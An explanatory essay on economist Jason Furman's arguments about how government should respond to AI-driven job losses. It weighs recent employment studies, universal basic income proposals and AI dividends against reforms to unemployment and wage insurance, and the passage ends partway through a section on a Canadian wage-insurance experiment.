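# Jason Furman on how government should respond to jobs lost to AI

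## Why Furman worries about automation

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, has argued since 2016 that governments should respond to job losses from artificial intelligence by improving policies they already have, such as unemployment benefits, training and help with finding work. He opposes the proposal, favored by some technologists, to replace existing programs for people on low incomes with a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. His position depends on an account of what automation has done to American workers over the past half century, but his own remarks about AI in 2026 put part of that account in doubt.

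Furman chaired the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the White House office that advises the president on economics, from August 2013 to January 2017. He had also served under President Clinton. At Harvard he now teaches economic policy and shares the teaching of the introductory course in economics. Harvard Kennedy School's public list of his outside activities includes consulting for OpenAI. The list covers only the latest reporting period and omits payment amounts. The consulting matters more for judging his claims about what AI can do than for judging his policy views, which he had formed by 2016.

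### Cheaper work, then less work

Furman presented his argument at a conference in September 2017 and published it two years later as a book chapter, *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future...* (Furman 2019). He began by complaining that rich countries had too little automation. Output per hour in the advanced economies had grown by 2.7% a year from 1996 to 2006, but by only 1.0% a year in the next decade. He wanted more AI, but worried about who would share in the gains.

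Furman's fear about AI is that "this time could be the same" as with earlier machines, with most people in work but wages growing further apart. He accepts that most of the jobs of the 1700s have gone, yet at almost any time about 95% of the Americans who want a job can find one. But he argues that the market keeps employment high by adjusting wages. When technology reduces the demand for some kind of work, pay for that work falls relative to other pay until employers will hire nearly everyone who still offers to do it. High employment can therefore coincide with a widening wage gap. In 1975 American workers with a high school degree earned over 70% as much as full-time workers with a college degree, but by 2016 they earned just over 50%.

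The wage figures compare one group with another, so they do not show that high school graduates became poorer in absolute terms. They do not isolate the effect of technology either, because Furman says relative pay also depends on how many people have a good education and how strong collective bargaining is.

Lower relative pay did not keep everyone in work. The labor force participation rate of men aged 25 to 54, meaning the share who were working or looking for work, fell from 98% in the 1950s to 89% in 2016. The fall was concentrated among men with a high school degree or less, whose relative pay also fell over that period. Furman therefore suspects that employers' demand for these men dropped, because if they had simply lost interest in working, their growing scarcity should have pushed their pay up. He blames technology for part of the drop and thinks globalization probably contributed.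 He treats men as the better guide to the future because women's participation rose steeply in the later twentieth century as social attitudes changed, which hid any effect of technology. By 2017, participation among women aged 25 to 54 had also been falling for about fifteen years, mostly among the less educated.

Furman worries about how long displaced workers will take to move into new jobs, though he does not think that robots will make people unemployable. The claim that displaced workers find new jobs describes the long run, the equilibrium an economy reaches once people have moved to the new work. It doesn't specify how long the move takes. Furman writes that this "short run" could last for decades, and that an economy could go through one such period after another. Prime-age men's labor force participation had been falling by nearly 0.2 percentage points a year. Twenty more years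 at that pace would lower it by almost four more points, even without a sudden wave of layoffs.

Other rich countries adopted much the same technology but fared differently. Income inequality rose more in the United States than in other major advanced economies, and labor force participation among prime-age men fell more steeply than in almost any other rich country. Furman concludes that institutions and policies, from taxes to wage bargaining to how people find jobs, help determine how technology affects workers. His case for responding to AI with familiar policies rather than a new paradigm depends on this conclusion. If policy made some of the damage worse, better policy can limit it. The comparison supports his argument but doesn't settle it, since countries differ in much besides their labor policies, and Furman says only that American institutions may be part of the reason.

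### From cashiers to White House economists

When Furman wrote the chapter, forecasters' estimates of the share of jobs threatened by automation ranged from 9% to about 50%, but they agreed much more about which workers held those jobs. In a White House report of December 2016, Furman's council judged 83% of occupations paying under $20 an hour to be at risk, compared with 4% of those paying over $40. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found highly automatable skills in 44% of jobs held by people without a high school degree and in 1% of jobs held by college graduates. Furman expected AI to do the most harm to people who had already fallen behind.

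For several years Furman saw little sign of upheaval. In *Policies for the future of work should be based on its past* (2024), he observed that work had changed surprisingly little in fifteen years of debate about its future, apart from the move to working from home. In a December 2025 Bloomberg interview, quoted in Gizmodo's *The Most Worrying Bits from Bloomberg's Worrisome AI Bubble Q&A*, he said that past fears about employment had been wrong every time. He expected businesses to adopt AI slowly, one use at a time, though he added that "anything could happen". In May 2026 he addressed Harvard's graduating students in a newspaper piece, *AI Is Not Our Destiny. You Are*, whose title restates the chapter's argument that technology does not determine our fate. *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI*, published in the Wall Street Journal that June, discussed Americans' anxiety about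 AI alongside technology's record of creating wealth and jobs.

His tone changed in October, after he built Econvitals, a website of economic data and analysis, largely with Anthropic's AI model Claude. He told Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, that if he were running the CEA again and had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". By his own account, the response was mostly negative. On 1 November he conceded that the example had closed off the conversation he wanted to start, but then strengthened the claim. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's 35 did when he ran it.

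Furman thinks a job's exposure to AI depends on its mix of tasks. As a junior staffer under Clinton, he tracked data, wrote short memos and drafted reports, and he thinks AI directed by senior economists could do 95% of that job. The other 5% was looking after his boss, Joseph Stiglitz, on trips. As chair, he spent most of his time briefing the president, testifying to Congress and sitting in meetings, which he thinks AI cannot do. He says the difference is not one of talent or even rank. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, a White House office that manages the policy process, run meetings and build coalitions, so he thinks they are probably safer than some senior economists at the CEA.

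This differs from 2017, when Furman worried about occupations paying less than $20 an hour. People who have or are pursuing doctorates in economics are far from that group. In his account, risk now depends on how much of a job consists of producing analysis at a computer, and pay and schooling no longer predict it.

*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collects several objections from other veterans of economic policy. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, said that its analysis is tailored to busy officials who want to know what a jobs report means for the president's agenda, and that "reading-the-room is paramount". Furman had already left the meetings to humans, so the disagreement is about whether a few people in those meetings can pass on enough context for AI to write the memos.

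Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, raised the objection that seems hardest to answer, that an office hiring only senior people saves money but stops training their successors. Members of Furman's staff went on to found the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research group, and to run economic policy at the Treasury. Furman's estimate of ten people covers the council's memos and reports but not this training. He does not dismiss the problem, and his November post separates whether AI could replace the staff from whether it should. Later that month he warned that the biggest risk from AI may go beyond the jobs it replaces and include damage to how people learn the jobs that remain, according to a Bloomberg article that the Russian news agency Prime summarized in *Бывший экономист Белого дома Фурман предрек замену экономистов на ИИ* (2026).

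Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in President Trump's first term, doubted that the number of jobs would fall at all. Mulligan had built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices needed more economists afterwards, because faster and better research increased the demand for it. Furman's calculation assumes that the council would produce only as much as it did in 2016. If a president asks for much more analysis because it takes less work to produce, ten people may not be enough. Both men rely only on their own experience, and one small office could not settle the question for the whole economy.

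### What the employment figures show

Furman wrote in November that hard choices were already facing "certain pockets of the labor market", and linked the phrase to a Stanford study. The study's August 2026 revision, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP for millions of American workers through June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how many of their tasks AI could help to do, and compares workers of the same age across the ranking. The study finds no widespread economy-wide displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in highly exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, compared with a 15% gap a year earlier. The study finds no comparable gap among experienced workers.

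The 19% is a relative figure. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revision, reports that since November 2022 employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and some of the young people missing from the exposed ones may be working there. The decline came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little sign of more of them leaving. It is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks and in work that draws on knowledge one can learn from a textbook, which fits Furman's description of his first job fairly well.

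Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and when they account for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates, two other possible explanations. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

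The Yale Budget Lab, which Furman's former staff helped to found, takes a calmer view of the labor market. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, as EconoTimes reported in *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The series began a year earlier with the Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), which tracked how fast the mix of occupations was changing and whether exposure to AI was associated with changes in employment or unemployment. Yale and Stanford agree about the economy as a whole but disagree about whether exposure matters in any part of it. Much of that disagreement could come from which workers they look at, because workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the labor force and a large gap among them can disappear in an average.

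A November report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would have produced, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Like the Stanford economists, the researchers trace the shortfall to people employers never hired. But a gap between employment and an old trend is weak evidence of what caused it, and the researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of it. The Stanford team tested similar explanations and thinks they don't fully account for the job losses among the young workers it studied.

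Research on new graduates is just as divided. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among graduates of the most exposed majors, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after they added people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both results can be true, because a computer science graduate who settles for work in a shop counts as employed, and trouble in a few majors may not change the unemployment rate for all graduates.

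Studies also disagree about AI's effect on pay. The Stanford study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues finds that employment has adjusted but that base pay has so far hardly changed. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, finds that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with the worst effects among the lowest earners, but detects no loss of jobs. This resembles the process Furman described in 2017, in which less-skilled people keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. The Stanford result suggests a different problem, that of graduates who cannot find a first job. Unemployment insurance replaces part of a laid-off worker's pay, so it does not help graduates who have no former wage.

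## Universal basic income: what its backers in tech want and why Furman objects

Unlike unemployment insurance, a universal basic income would reach graduates who cannot find a first job. In *AI and the Economy* (2018), Furman and Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, describe three features that set it apart from most existing programs. Nearly everyone receives it, and eligibility may depend on age or citizenship but usually not on income. It comes as cash, whereas many current benefits cover only food, heating or housing. Recipients do not have to work, look for work or study. Most proposals set the payment near the poverty line.

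Furman opposed universal basic income while he was still in the White House. In a July 2016 speech, he said that paying every citizen was unlikely to solve the economic strains that robots might cause, according to Business Insider's *Obama's top economic advisor doesn't like the idea of giving people money*.

### Three claims in one proposal

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a 2016 blog post that he was "fairly confident" the country would eventually adopt some version of a basic income, as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created "massive new wealth". The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025) quotes the post, in which he also promised to help fund a study. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* reports that in July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that society would want a new economic model for sharing AI's gains, and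 that he was still "kind of excited about universal basic income". In May 2026 The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* still listed him among those interested in the idea.

Elon Musk wants something more generous. In 2017 he said of basic income, "I don't think we're going to have a choice", and by 2024 he was predicting a "universal high income" instead. In a post on 17 April 2026, reproduced in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), he called federal checks "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". He expects no inflation because he thinks AI and robots will increase the supply of goods far more than the money supply. The post gives no amount, and Fortune (2026) had noted in February that he had said little about how the policy would work.

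Musk's reasoning works only if the extra goods arrive in time. Martin Ford, a futurist who supports basic income, told Quartz he worries that AI will put people out of work before it produces the growth that would pay for the checks.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, gave a different reason in 2017. He wanted a basic income to "give everyone a cushion to try new things", such as starting a business.

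The three men make different claims. Musk's proposal depends on work disappearing. Altman also expects technology to eliminate jobs, but he adds that people should share in the wealth it creates, a view that makes sense even if most people keep their jobs. Zuckerberg's argument doesn't depend on AI at all. Some longtime supporters dislike the emphasis on joblessness. BIEN's *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026), published by an international network of basic income supporters, argues that the strongest case for the policy never depended on work disappearing. It makes the weaker claim that AI is changing the labor market faster than welfare states can handle, and points out that US employers blamed AI for 38,579 of the 97,006 job cuts they announced in May 2026. The reasons employers gave may not be the real ones.

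Supporters also disagree about what a basic income should replace. Charles Murray, a libertarian political scientist, proposed in 2006 giving $10,000 a year to every citizen aged 21 or over and abolishing other benefits, including Social Security. Andy Stern, a former union president, would pay $12,000 to adults under 65. He would end food stamps, housing vouchers and the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earnings, but keep health and disability benefits. Others see the payment as a base to which people add wages. Natalie Foster, who runs the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, told The New Republic that it should work like a trampoline from which people can jump to something better. Musk did not mention any program that his checks would replace in his April post.

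### Matching people to jobs

Furman worries about how displaced workers will move into new jobs, not about permanent joblessness, so in his 2019 chapter he treats training and job-search help as a more direct remedy than a basic income. A monthly check would help these workers pay their bills but wouldn't make them easier to hire.

Furman and Seamans think the case for targeted help that builds on past successes is stronger the more AI resembles a series of separate shocks to particular industries. In 2018 they thought separate shocks were more likely, because AI had mostly made prediction cheaper. They thought that disrupting the whole economy at once would require something closer to "general AI".

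Furman's view of AI has changed considerably since 2017, when he and Jared Bernstein argued against basic income in a public debate in New York (Intelligence Squared U.S., 2017). Murray and Stern argued for it. Murray predicted that AI would hollow out white-collar work such as accountancy and paralegal jobs. Furman replied that, according to one study, AI was replacing only about 2% of lawyers' work each year, roughly the normal pace of productivity growth. Murray had the better sense of which jobs were at risk, and by November 2026 Furman believed that AI could do most of the work of his old council.

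However, mass joblessness has not arrived. The US unemployment rate was 4.1% in November 2026, according to Sperling's *On AI* (2026). AI now looks much more like the general technology Furman and Seamans had in mind, but job losses remain confined to a few groups. Their case for targeted help therefore still fits the employment figures, though it would weaken if losses spread across the economy.

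### Ten households and a fixed budget

Furman's other main objection would apply even if the forecasts of joblessness were right. Current benefits go mostly to the poorer half of the population. If the government divided the same money equally among everyone, the poorest would get less, and inequality would rise.

Suppose a country has ten households and spends $100,000 on benefits, all of it on the poorer five, who get $20,000 each. If it splits the $100,000 equally, every household gets $10,000 and the poorer five lose half their support. To give all ten households $20,000, it must spend $200,000 and raise another $100,000 in tax. The effect on each household then depends on how much of that tax it pays.

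| Policy | Total spending | Net gain, each poorer household | Net gain, each richer household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits for the poorer five only | $100,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Same budget, split equally | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $20,000 for all; richer five pay the extra $100,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| $20,000 for all; every household pays $10,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

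The third row shows the advocates' reply. Each of the richer households receives $20,000 and pays $20,000 in new tax, so everyone ends up where they are under the targeted system. Stern mentioned during the 2017 debate that he would claw money back from people on higher incomes, but he and Murray said little more about it. A reader who commented on BIEN's report of the debate was disappointed that they had not explained that a billionaire would return the whole payment, and more, in tax. In the fourth row, a basic income with a badly designed tax does no more for the poor than cutting their benefits in half, which shows why Furman keeps asking where the money comes from.

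Furman allows for this reply in his chapter, where he says that a universal payment could not easily meet the needs of the poorest households unless the government took a much larger share of the economy in tax. He therefore disagrees with the advocates partly about politics, since he doubts that Americans would accept such taxes, and partly about how to spend the money if they did. In the debate he said he would spend new revenue on preschool first and then on college and training.

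Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, has a further objection to the arrangement in the third row. According to Quartz, he wrote in 2019 that governments should avoid paying money to the same people they collect it from. Higher taxes can discourage work and investment, and here half of the spending goes back to the people who financed it. But targeted benefits have a similar drawback, because they have to shrink as a family's income rises, which feels to the family much like a tax.

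Furman also pointed out in 2017 that existing programs give more to families with several children and to people who have lost their jobs. An equal payment for every adult would not adjust for either, so a large family or an unemployed worker could lose money even if the poor as a group did not. Murray conceded part of this, calculating that under Stern's plan single mothers would receive about as much as they do now, while most other people on low incomes would gain.

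The two sides often failed to answer each other's arguments because they assumed different budgets. Murray described a couple with a combined income of $28,000 who would have $52,000 if each received $12,000. Furman replied that abolishing every income-support program outside Social Security would free about $300 billion a year, enough for $1,500 a person. The couple would then have $31,000, minus the food and housing help they had lost. Furman assumed no tax increase, but Murray's figure requires a large one. The audience sided with Furman and Bernstein. Opposition to basic income rose from 20% to 61% during the evening, though people who attend such debates are not representative of the public.

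Cost estimates also vary with what they leave out. In the debate, Furman estimated that each opponent's plan would cost about $1.8 trillion a year. A year later, he and Seamans estimated that a basic income would need about $1 trillion in additional revenue, after savings from the programs it replaced. That would mean roughly doubling payroll taxes or raising individual income taxes by half. In Singh (2025), *Robert Seamans On The Economic Effects Of AI*, Seamans put the full cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month at around $3 trillion. Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute told Semafor in April 2026 that the same payment to every American would cost $3.7 trillion, half of the federal budget.

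In the example, the total cost is $200,000 and the additional revenue is $100,000, yet the third row shows no more money moving from rich to poor than the first. So the large totals exaggerate how much better or worse off people would be. They are still useful, because Congress would have to pass the taxes before anyone received the checks.

### Does cash make people take risks?

Zuckerberg's claim about a cushion can be tested against places that already share oil revenue with their residents. Furman and Seamans looked at such places, including Alaska, Norway and some Gulf states, and found little evidence of extra entrepreneurship or innovation. They add that lenders may become more cautious if they expect entrepreneurs to take bigger risks, which could offset some of the benefit.

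This evidence is fairly weak. Norway's oil fund helps finance the government's budget and does not send residents regular checks. Alaska's fund pays residents an annual dividend, but it is far less than $12,000 and not enough to live on while starting a company. Seamans told Singh in November 2025 that he had still seen no convincing evidence that basic income encourages entrepreneurship, and that the burden of proof is on those who claim it does.

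The study that Altman promised in 2016 offers a closer test. OpenResearch, a nonprofit he founded, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month between 2020 and 2023, with no conditions. The trial was randomized, so differences between recipients and a comparison group should reflect the money rather than the kind of person who applied for it. Quartz reports that recipients spent the money mainly on basic needs and had more financial stability and more control over their lives. Physical health and academic performance did not improve significantly. Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the research, said that "the average effects across outcomes were limited".

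Critics and supporters emphasize different results from such trials. Bourne told Semafor that recipients in American trials had worked less and had more leisure, with little evidence of more successful entrepreneurship or lasting gains in mental health. The New Republic says that hundreds of trials have had positive results, and that supporters usually stress that the money helps people find better jobs or return to school. Whether a payment spent on rent and food counts as a success depends on whether its purpose was to relieve hardship or to create entrepreneurs.

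The OpenResearch trial can show how people on low incomes respond to an extra $1,000 a month when they know that it will stop. People who received the money permanently might take more risks or work less. The trial also cannot show what would happen to wages, rents and prices if everyone received the money. Murray told the 2017 audience that the key to a basic income was that "everybody else is getting the $12,000 and everybody knows it", because relatives and friends would then expect more of one another. An experiment that pays a small number of people cannot test that. Nor does the trial test Furman's arithmetic, since it did not abolish any benefits or raise anyone's taxes.

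### Paying people to work

Furman and Seamans compare basic income with two policies that tie support to employment. The first is a wage subsidy, which adds to the earnings of low-paid workers. The largest American example is the Earned Income Tax Credit. In 2017 it paid a single parent with two children 40 cents for each dollar earned, up to a maximum credit of $5,616. Once income passed $18,340, the credit fell by about 21 cents for each further dollar, reaching zero at $45,007. Workers without qualifying children could get at most $510.

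President Obama and Paul Ryan, the Republican Speaker of the House, both proposed a larger earned income tax credit for workers without children. Furman and Seamans estimate that some of these proposals would cost about $5 billion a year. Research they cite found that the credit draws people into work, whereas a basic income gives no one an extra reason to take a job. They also describe a much larger subsidy, paid through employers, that the economist Edmund Phelps proposed in 1997. It might add $7 an hour to the pay of someone on the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Workers would not have to claim it, but the government could not adjust the amount to a family's circumstances.

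Wage subsidies would cost $5 billion, far less than the $1 trillion, but the two sums would pay for very different things. The $5 billion would fund a modest improvement for one group of workers. It would give nothing to people without a wage, including the graduates struggling to find a first job.

Guaranteed jobs would cover them. Furman and Seamans estimate that if 10 million people took government jobs at $15 an hour, the cost would be $300 billion a year or more, roughly the wages for 2,000 hours of work each. The public would get something in return, but they warn that such a program would be hard to run, could distort the labor market and might trap people in low-paid jobs with no prospects. Bernstein was more enthusiastic, and told the 2017 audience that he would guarantee people on low and moderate incomes a job instead of an income. Sperling cites research showing that people who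 joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, a New Deal jobs program of the 1930s, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. In 2018, Furman and Seamans wanted more research and experiments on all three policies, though they thought that wage subsidies might raise employment with fewer side effects than a basic income.

### From basic income to AI dividends

In 2026 the debate moved toward giving the public a share of AI companies' profits. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, proposed an "AI Dividend", a direct payment that would start automatically when economic indicators crossed set thresholds. Bores told Semafor in April that a tax on AI use and government stakes in leading AI companies would pay for it. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies, which *Silicon Valley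 Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) valued at $7 trillion. In June, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) reported that President Trump's White House also seemed interested in public ownership. Seventy percent of Americans support making AI companies share stock with a public fund, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that a government with such a large stake would have a strong incentive to make sure the companies never failed. It might also regulate them leniently, because its dividends would depend on their profits.

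These plans partly avoid the trade-off in Furman's arithmetic, because a dividend from AI profits need not come out of food assistance or Medicaid. But Furman writes in his chapter that any additional safety-net spending raises the same question about targeting. If an AI fund provided $100,000 for the ten households, the government could give $10,000 to each of them or $20,000 to each of the poorer five. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Clinton and Obama, fears that equal payments would also leave less money for creating jobs. He wants government to aim for full employment, partly because workers have more power to raise their pay when jobs are plentiful, and partly because he thinks Americans will not accept a check in place of meaningful work.

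Furman has moved some way toward the people who want to share AI's gains. In his 2024 essay, he admitted that economists do not know enough about creating good jobs and connecting people to them for governments to rely on employment policy alone. Taxes and benefits are less satisfying, he wrote, but much better understood, because "a dollar is a dollar" and the government knows roughly who receives it. He thought the gains from automation might go mostly to a small group of workers or the owners of capital, and in that case he wanted higher taxes at the top and "broader benefits for everyone else".

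That is close to Altman's argument about sharing wealth, and it doesn't require work to disappear. Furman also has fewer policy options than some of his allies. Sperling, in Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, wants policy to steer AI toward helping workers instead of replacing them. In his 2024 essay, Furman calls this kind of steering unrealistic and warns that it would probably produce less technology rather than better technology. If the government cannot choose which jobs AI replaces, it has to rely more on taxes and benefits when the gains go to a few.

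The 2024 essay never mentions basic income, and broader benefits need not mean equal payments to everyone. Furman's last explicit published arguments on the subject appear to be in the 2018 paper and the 2019 chapter, which he had presented in 2017. He does not seem to have taken a public position on basic income or AI dividends in 2025 or 2026. Seamans had not changed his mind by November 2025, when he told Singh that a basic income was "politically a complete nonstarter" and that he would rather expand health care programs and strengthen the Earned Income Tax Credit.

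## Unemployment insurance and wage insurance

Furman's alternative to a basic income starts with better insurance for people who lose their jobs. In July 2016, the same month he criticized basic income, he gave a talk in Washington that listed six faults in American unemployment insurance and a remedy for each. Furman (2016), in *The Economic Case for Strengthening Unemployment Insurance*, gave three reasons to act: labor force participation was falling, low interest rates left less room to fight the next recession, and more people were working as contractors or temporary staff. He did not include AI among these reasons.

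Unemployment insurance dates from 1935. Employers pay state and federal payroll taxes, and the state pays laid-off workers part of their old wage for a limited time. To qualify, workers must have lost their job through no fault of their own, have earned enough over roughly a year, and be looking for another job. States set the amount and duration of benefits. Most pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, published in July 2026 by Equitable Growth, a Washington research group.

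### Six faults and their remedies

Furman's first complaint was that too few people received benefits. Fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received them in January 2016, according to the White House's *Improving Economic Security by Strengthening and Modernizing the Unemployment Insurance System* (2016), which announced many of the same reforms. Furman wanted to require every state to cover part-time workers, newer entrants to the labor market, some low-paid and intermittent workers, and people who leave a job for pressing family reasons, such as escaping domestic violence. He also wanted to require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits, including the nine that had cut their maximum below that.

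In a recession, the Extended Benefits program is supposed to add 13 to 20 weeks of unemployment benefits. Furman considered it ineffective because the federal government paid only half the cost and the extra weeks stopped when high unemployment persisted. He proposed a permanent, fully federally funded program that would automatically add up to 52 weeks in any state where unemployment was high or rising fast. Without such a program, workers have to wait for Congress to act in each recession.

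The system also encouraged layoffs. If a firm with 50 employees loses a fifth of its business and lays off ten people, they can collect benefits, but if it cuts everyone to four days a week, the staff may get nothing for the lost day. Work-sharing programs pay all 50 a partial benefit when their hours are cut. Furman wanted to give states incentives to create these programs, and later pointed to Germany's success with reduced hours during the financial crisis. He also wanted states to let people keep their benefits during an apprenticeship or on-the-job training, even though recipients normally have to be looking for work.

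Many states could not afford even the existing benefits in a deep recession. Thirty-six borrowed from the federal government after the 2008 crisis. Furman proposed to lower the federal unemployment tax rate from 0.8% to 0.167% but apply it to the first $40,000 of each worker's pay instead of the first $7,000. For a worker earning $40,000 or more, the employer's annual tax would rise from $56 to $66.80.

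Most employers were paying 0.6% in 2016, or $42 a worker, because a surcharge of 0.2 percentage points had expired in 2011. Furman's 0.8% seems to assume that Congress would restore the surcharge first. Compared with what most employers were paying, the increase would have been $24.80 a worker rather than $10.80. Both amounts are small, and the employer's tax for a worker earning $15,000 would have fallen to about $25. States would also have had to tax a larger part of each wage to support their own funds.

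The sixth fault was that unemployment insurance does nothing for people who find a new job at much lower pay. To fix this, Furman proposed wage insurance, which would cover part of the difference.

### Do benefits keep people out of work?

In their 2026 Wall Street Journal article *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and Phil Gramm argue against expanding the safety net in response to AI. Solon is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and Gramm is a former Republican senator. They say that earlier efforts to cushion such transitions did little for the workers involved and raised the cost to everyone else. They think a country gains most from a new technology when workers and capital move quickly to new uses, and that safety nets could leave millions idle.

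Furman had addressed the fear that unemployment benefits encourage idleness in 2016, under the heading "The Downsides of UI Have Been Overstated". He cited a study of Austria by the economists David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber. Among Austrians entitled to 20 weeks of benefits, the share leaving unemployment each week jumped when the benefits ran out, but the share starting jobs showed no comparable jump. Most of the extra people leaving had stopped looking for work, or at least stopped registering as unemployed. Economists had often read such jumps as a sign that people waited until their last check before taking a job.

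The Austrian study removes one piece of evidence against benefits, but doesn't show that they are harmless. People could search a little less hard in every week they receive benefits without causing a jump when the benefits end. In *The Unemployment Pandemic*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Furman (2020) accepted that benefits act like a high tax on returning to work. But he said they also keep some people in the labor force, because recipients have to keep looking for work, and let recipients wait for a job that suits them better.

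The pandemic tested this argument with unusually generous benefits. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and about 68% of recipients received more than their old wage. Furman told the subcommittee that earlier research had not covered benefits this high and that common sense suggested they discouraged some people from working. He still opposed letting them lapse. In April there were 4.6 unemployed people for every job opening, up from 0.8 in February, so he thought the shortage of jobs mattered far more than reluctance to work. He estimated that, leaving aside any effect on people's willingness to work, ending the expanded benefits that July would cut GDP by about 2.5% in the second half of the year and reduce employment by an average of 2 million jobs over the next year.

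Furman wanted the supplement to unemployment benefits to rise and fall with the unemployment rate. He and three others, including Glenn Hubbard, who had chaired President George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, proposed replacing the flat $600 a week with up to 40% of a worker's previous wage, capped at $400 a week, in states where unemployment was around 15%. The supplement would shrink as unemployment fell and end at about 7%.

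This rule suits recessions better than job losses from AI. If AI eliminates paralegal jobs across the country while other employers keep hiring, state unemployment rates may barely move. The paralegals would then get neither the supplement nor Furman's 52 extra weeks, however long they needed to find a new line of work. With national unemployment still low in late 2026, such an automatic program would be inactive in most of the country.

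Furman had pointed out in his 2024 essay that the United States already has the kind of flexible labor market Solon and Gramm want. Its unemployment benefits are among the least generous in the OECD, yet its employment rate for people aged 25 to 54 is toward the bottom. The comparison cannot prove that benefits are harmless, but it suggests that generous benefits are not the main thing keeping Americans out of work.

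### Half of the lost wage

Wage insurance is less open to the criticism that it keeps people out of work, because it pays them only after they take a job. The White House plan of January 2016 would have replaced half of lost wages, up to $10,000 over two years. It would have covered workers who lost a job they had held for at least three years and took a new one paying less than $50,000. The administration wanted to help experienced workers whose skills were worth less to a new employer. On average, they earned at least 10% less after losing a job, and those with more than twenty years in the old job earned nearly a quarter less.

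| Old salary | New salary | Half the annual loss | First-year payment | Second-year payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000 | $36,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| $120,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $120,000 | $49,000 | $35,500 | $10,000 | $0 |

The worker in the first row reaches the $10,000 cap during the second year. The worker in the second row loses far more but gets nothing, because the new job pays over $50,000. Because the $50,000 limit is fixed, the worker in the third row would do better to take the lower salary. Over two years, a job paying $49,000 plus wage insurance is worth $108,000, while a job paying $52,000 is worth $104,000.

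In 2016 the $50,000 pay limit kept public money from going to people who were still fairly comfortable. The limit is a bigger drawback if AI displaces well-paid office workers, including some economists, as Furman now expects, because they would qualify only if their pay fell below that amount. The three-year rule would also exclude most of the workers in their early twenties who appear to be doing worse now.

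### Evidence from Canada and the United States

When the White House announced the plan, Furman and Jeffrey Zients, who then ran the National Economic Council, cited a Canadian study as evidence that wage insurance helps people leave unemployment faster. In *The Obama administration pushes for a better response to unemployment* (2016), the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, backed most of the unemployment insurance reforms but argued that Furman and Zients had read that study too favorably.

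The Canadian experiment ran in the mid-1990s and enrolled 8,144 displaced workers, half chosen at random to receive the offer. It was more generous than the Obama plan, covering 75% of lost earnings, up to C$250 a week (Voyer 2010, *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*). But workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and payments stopped two years after the offer.

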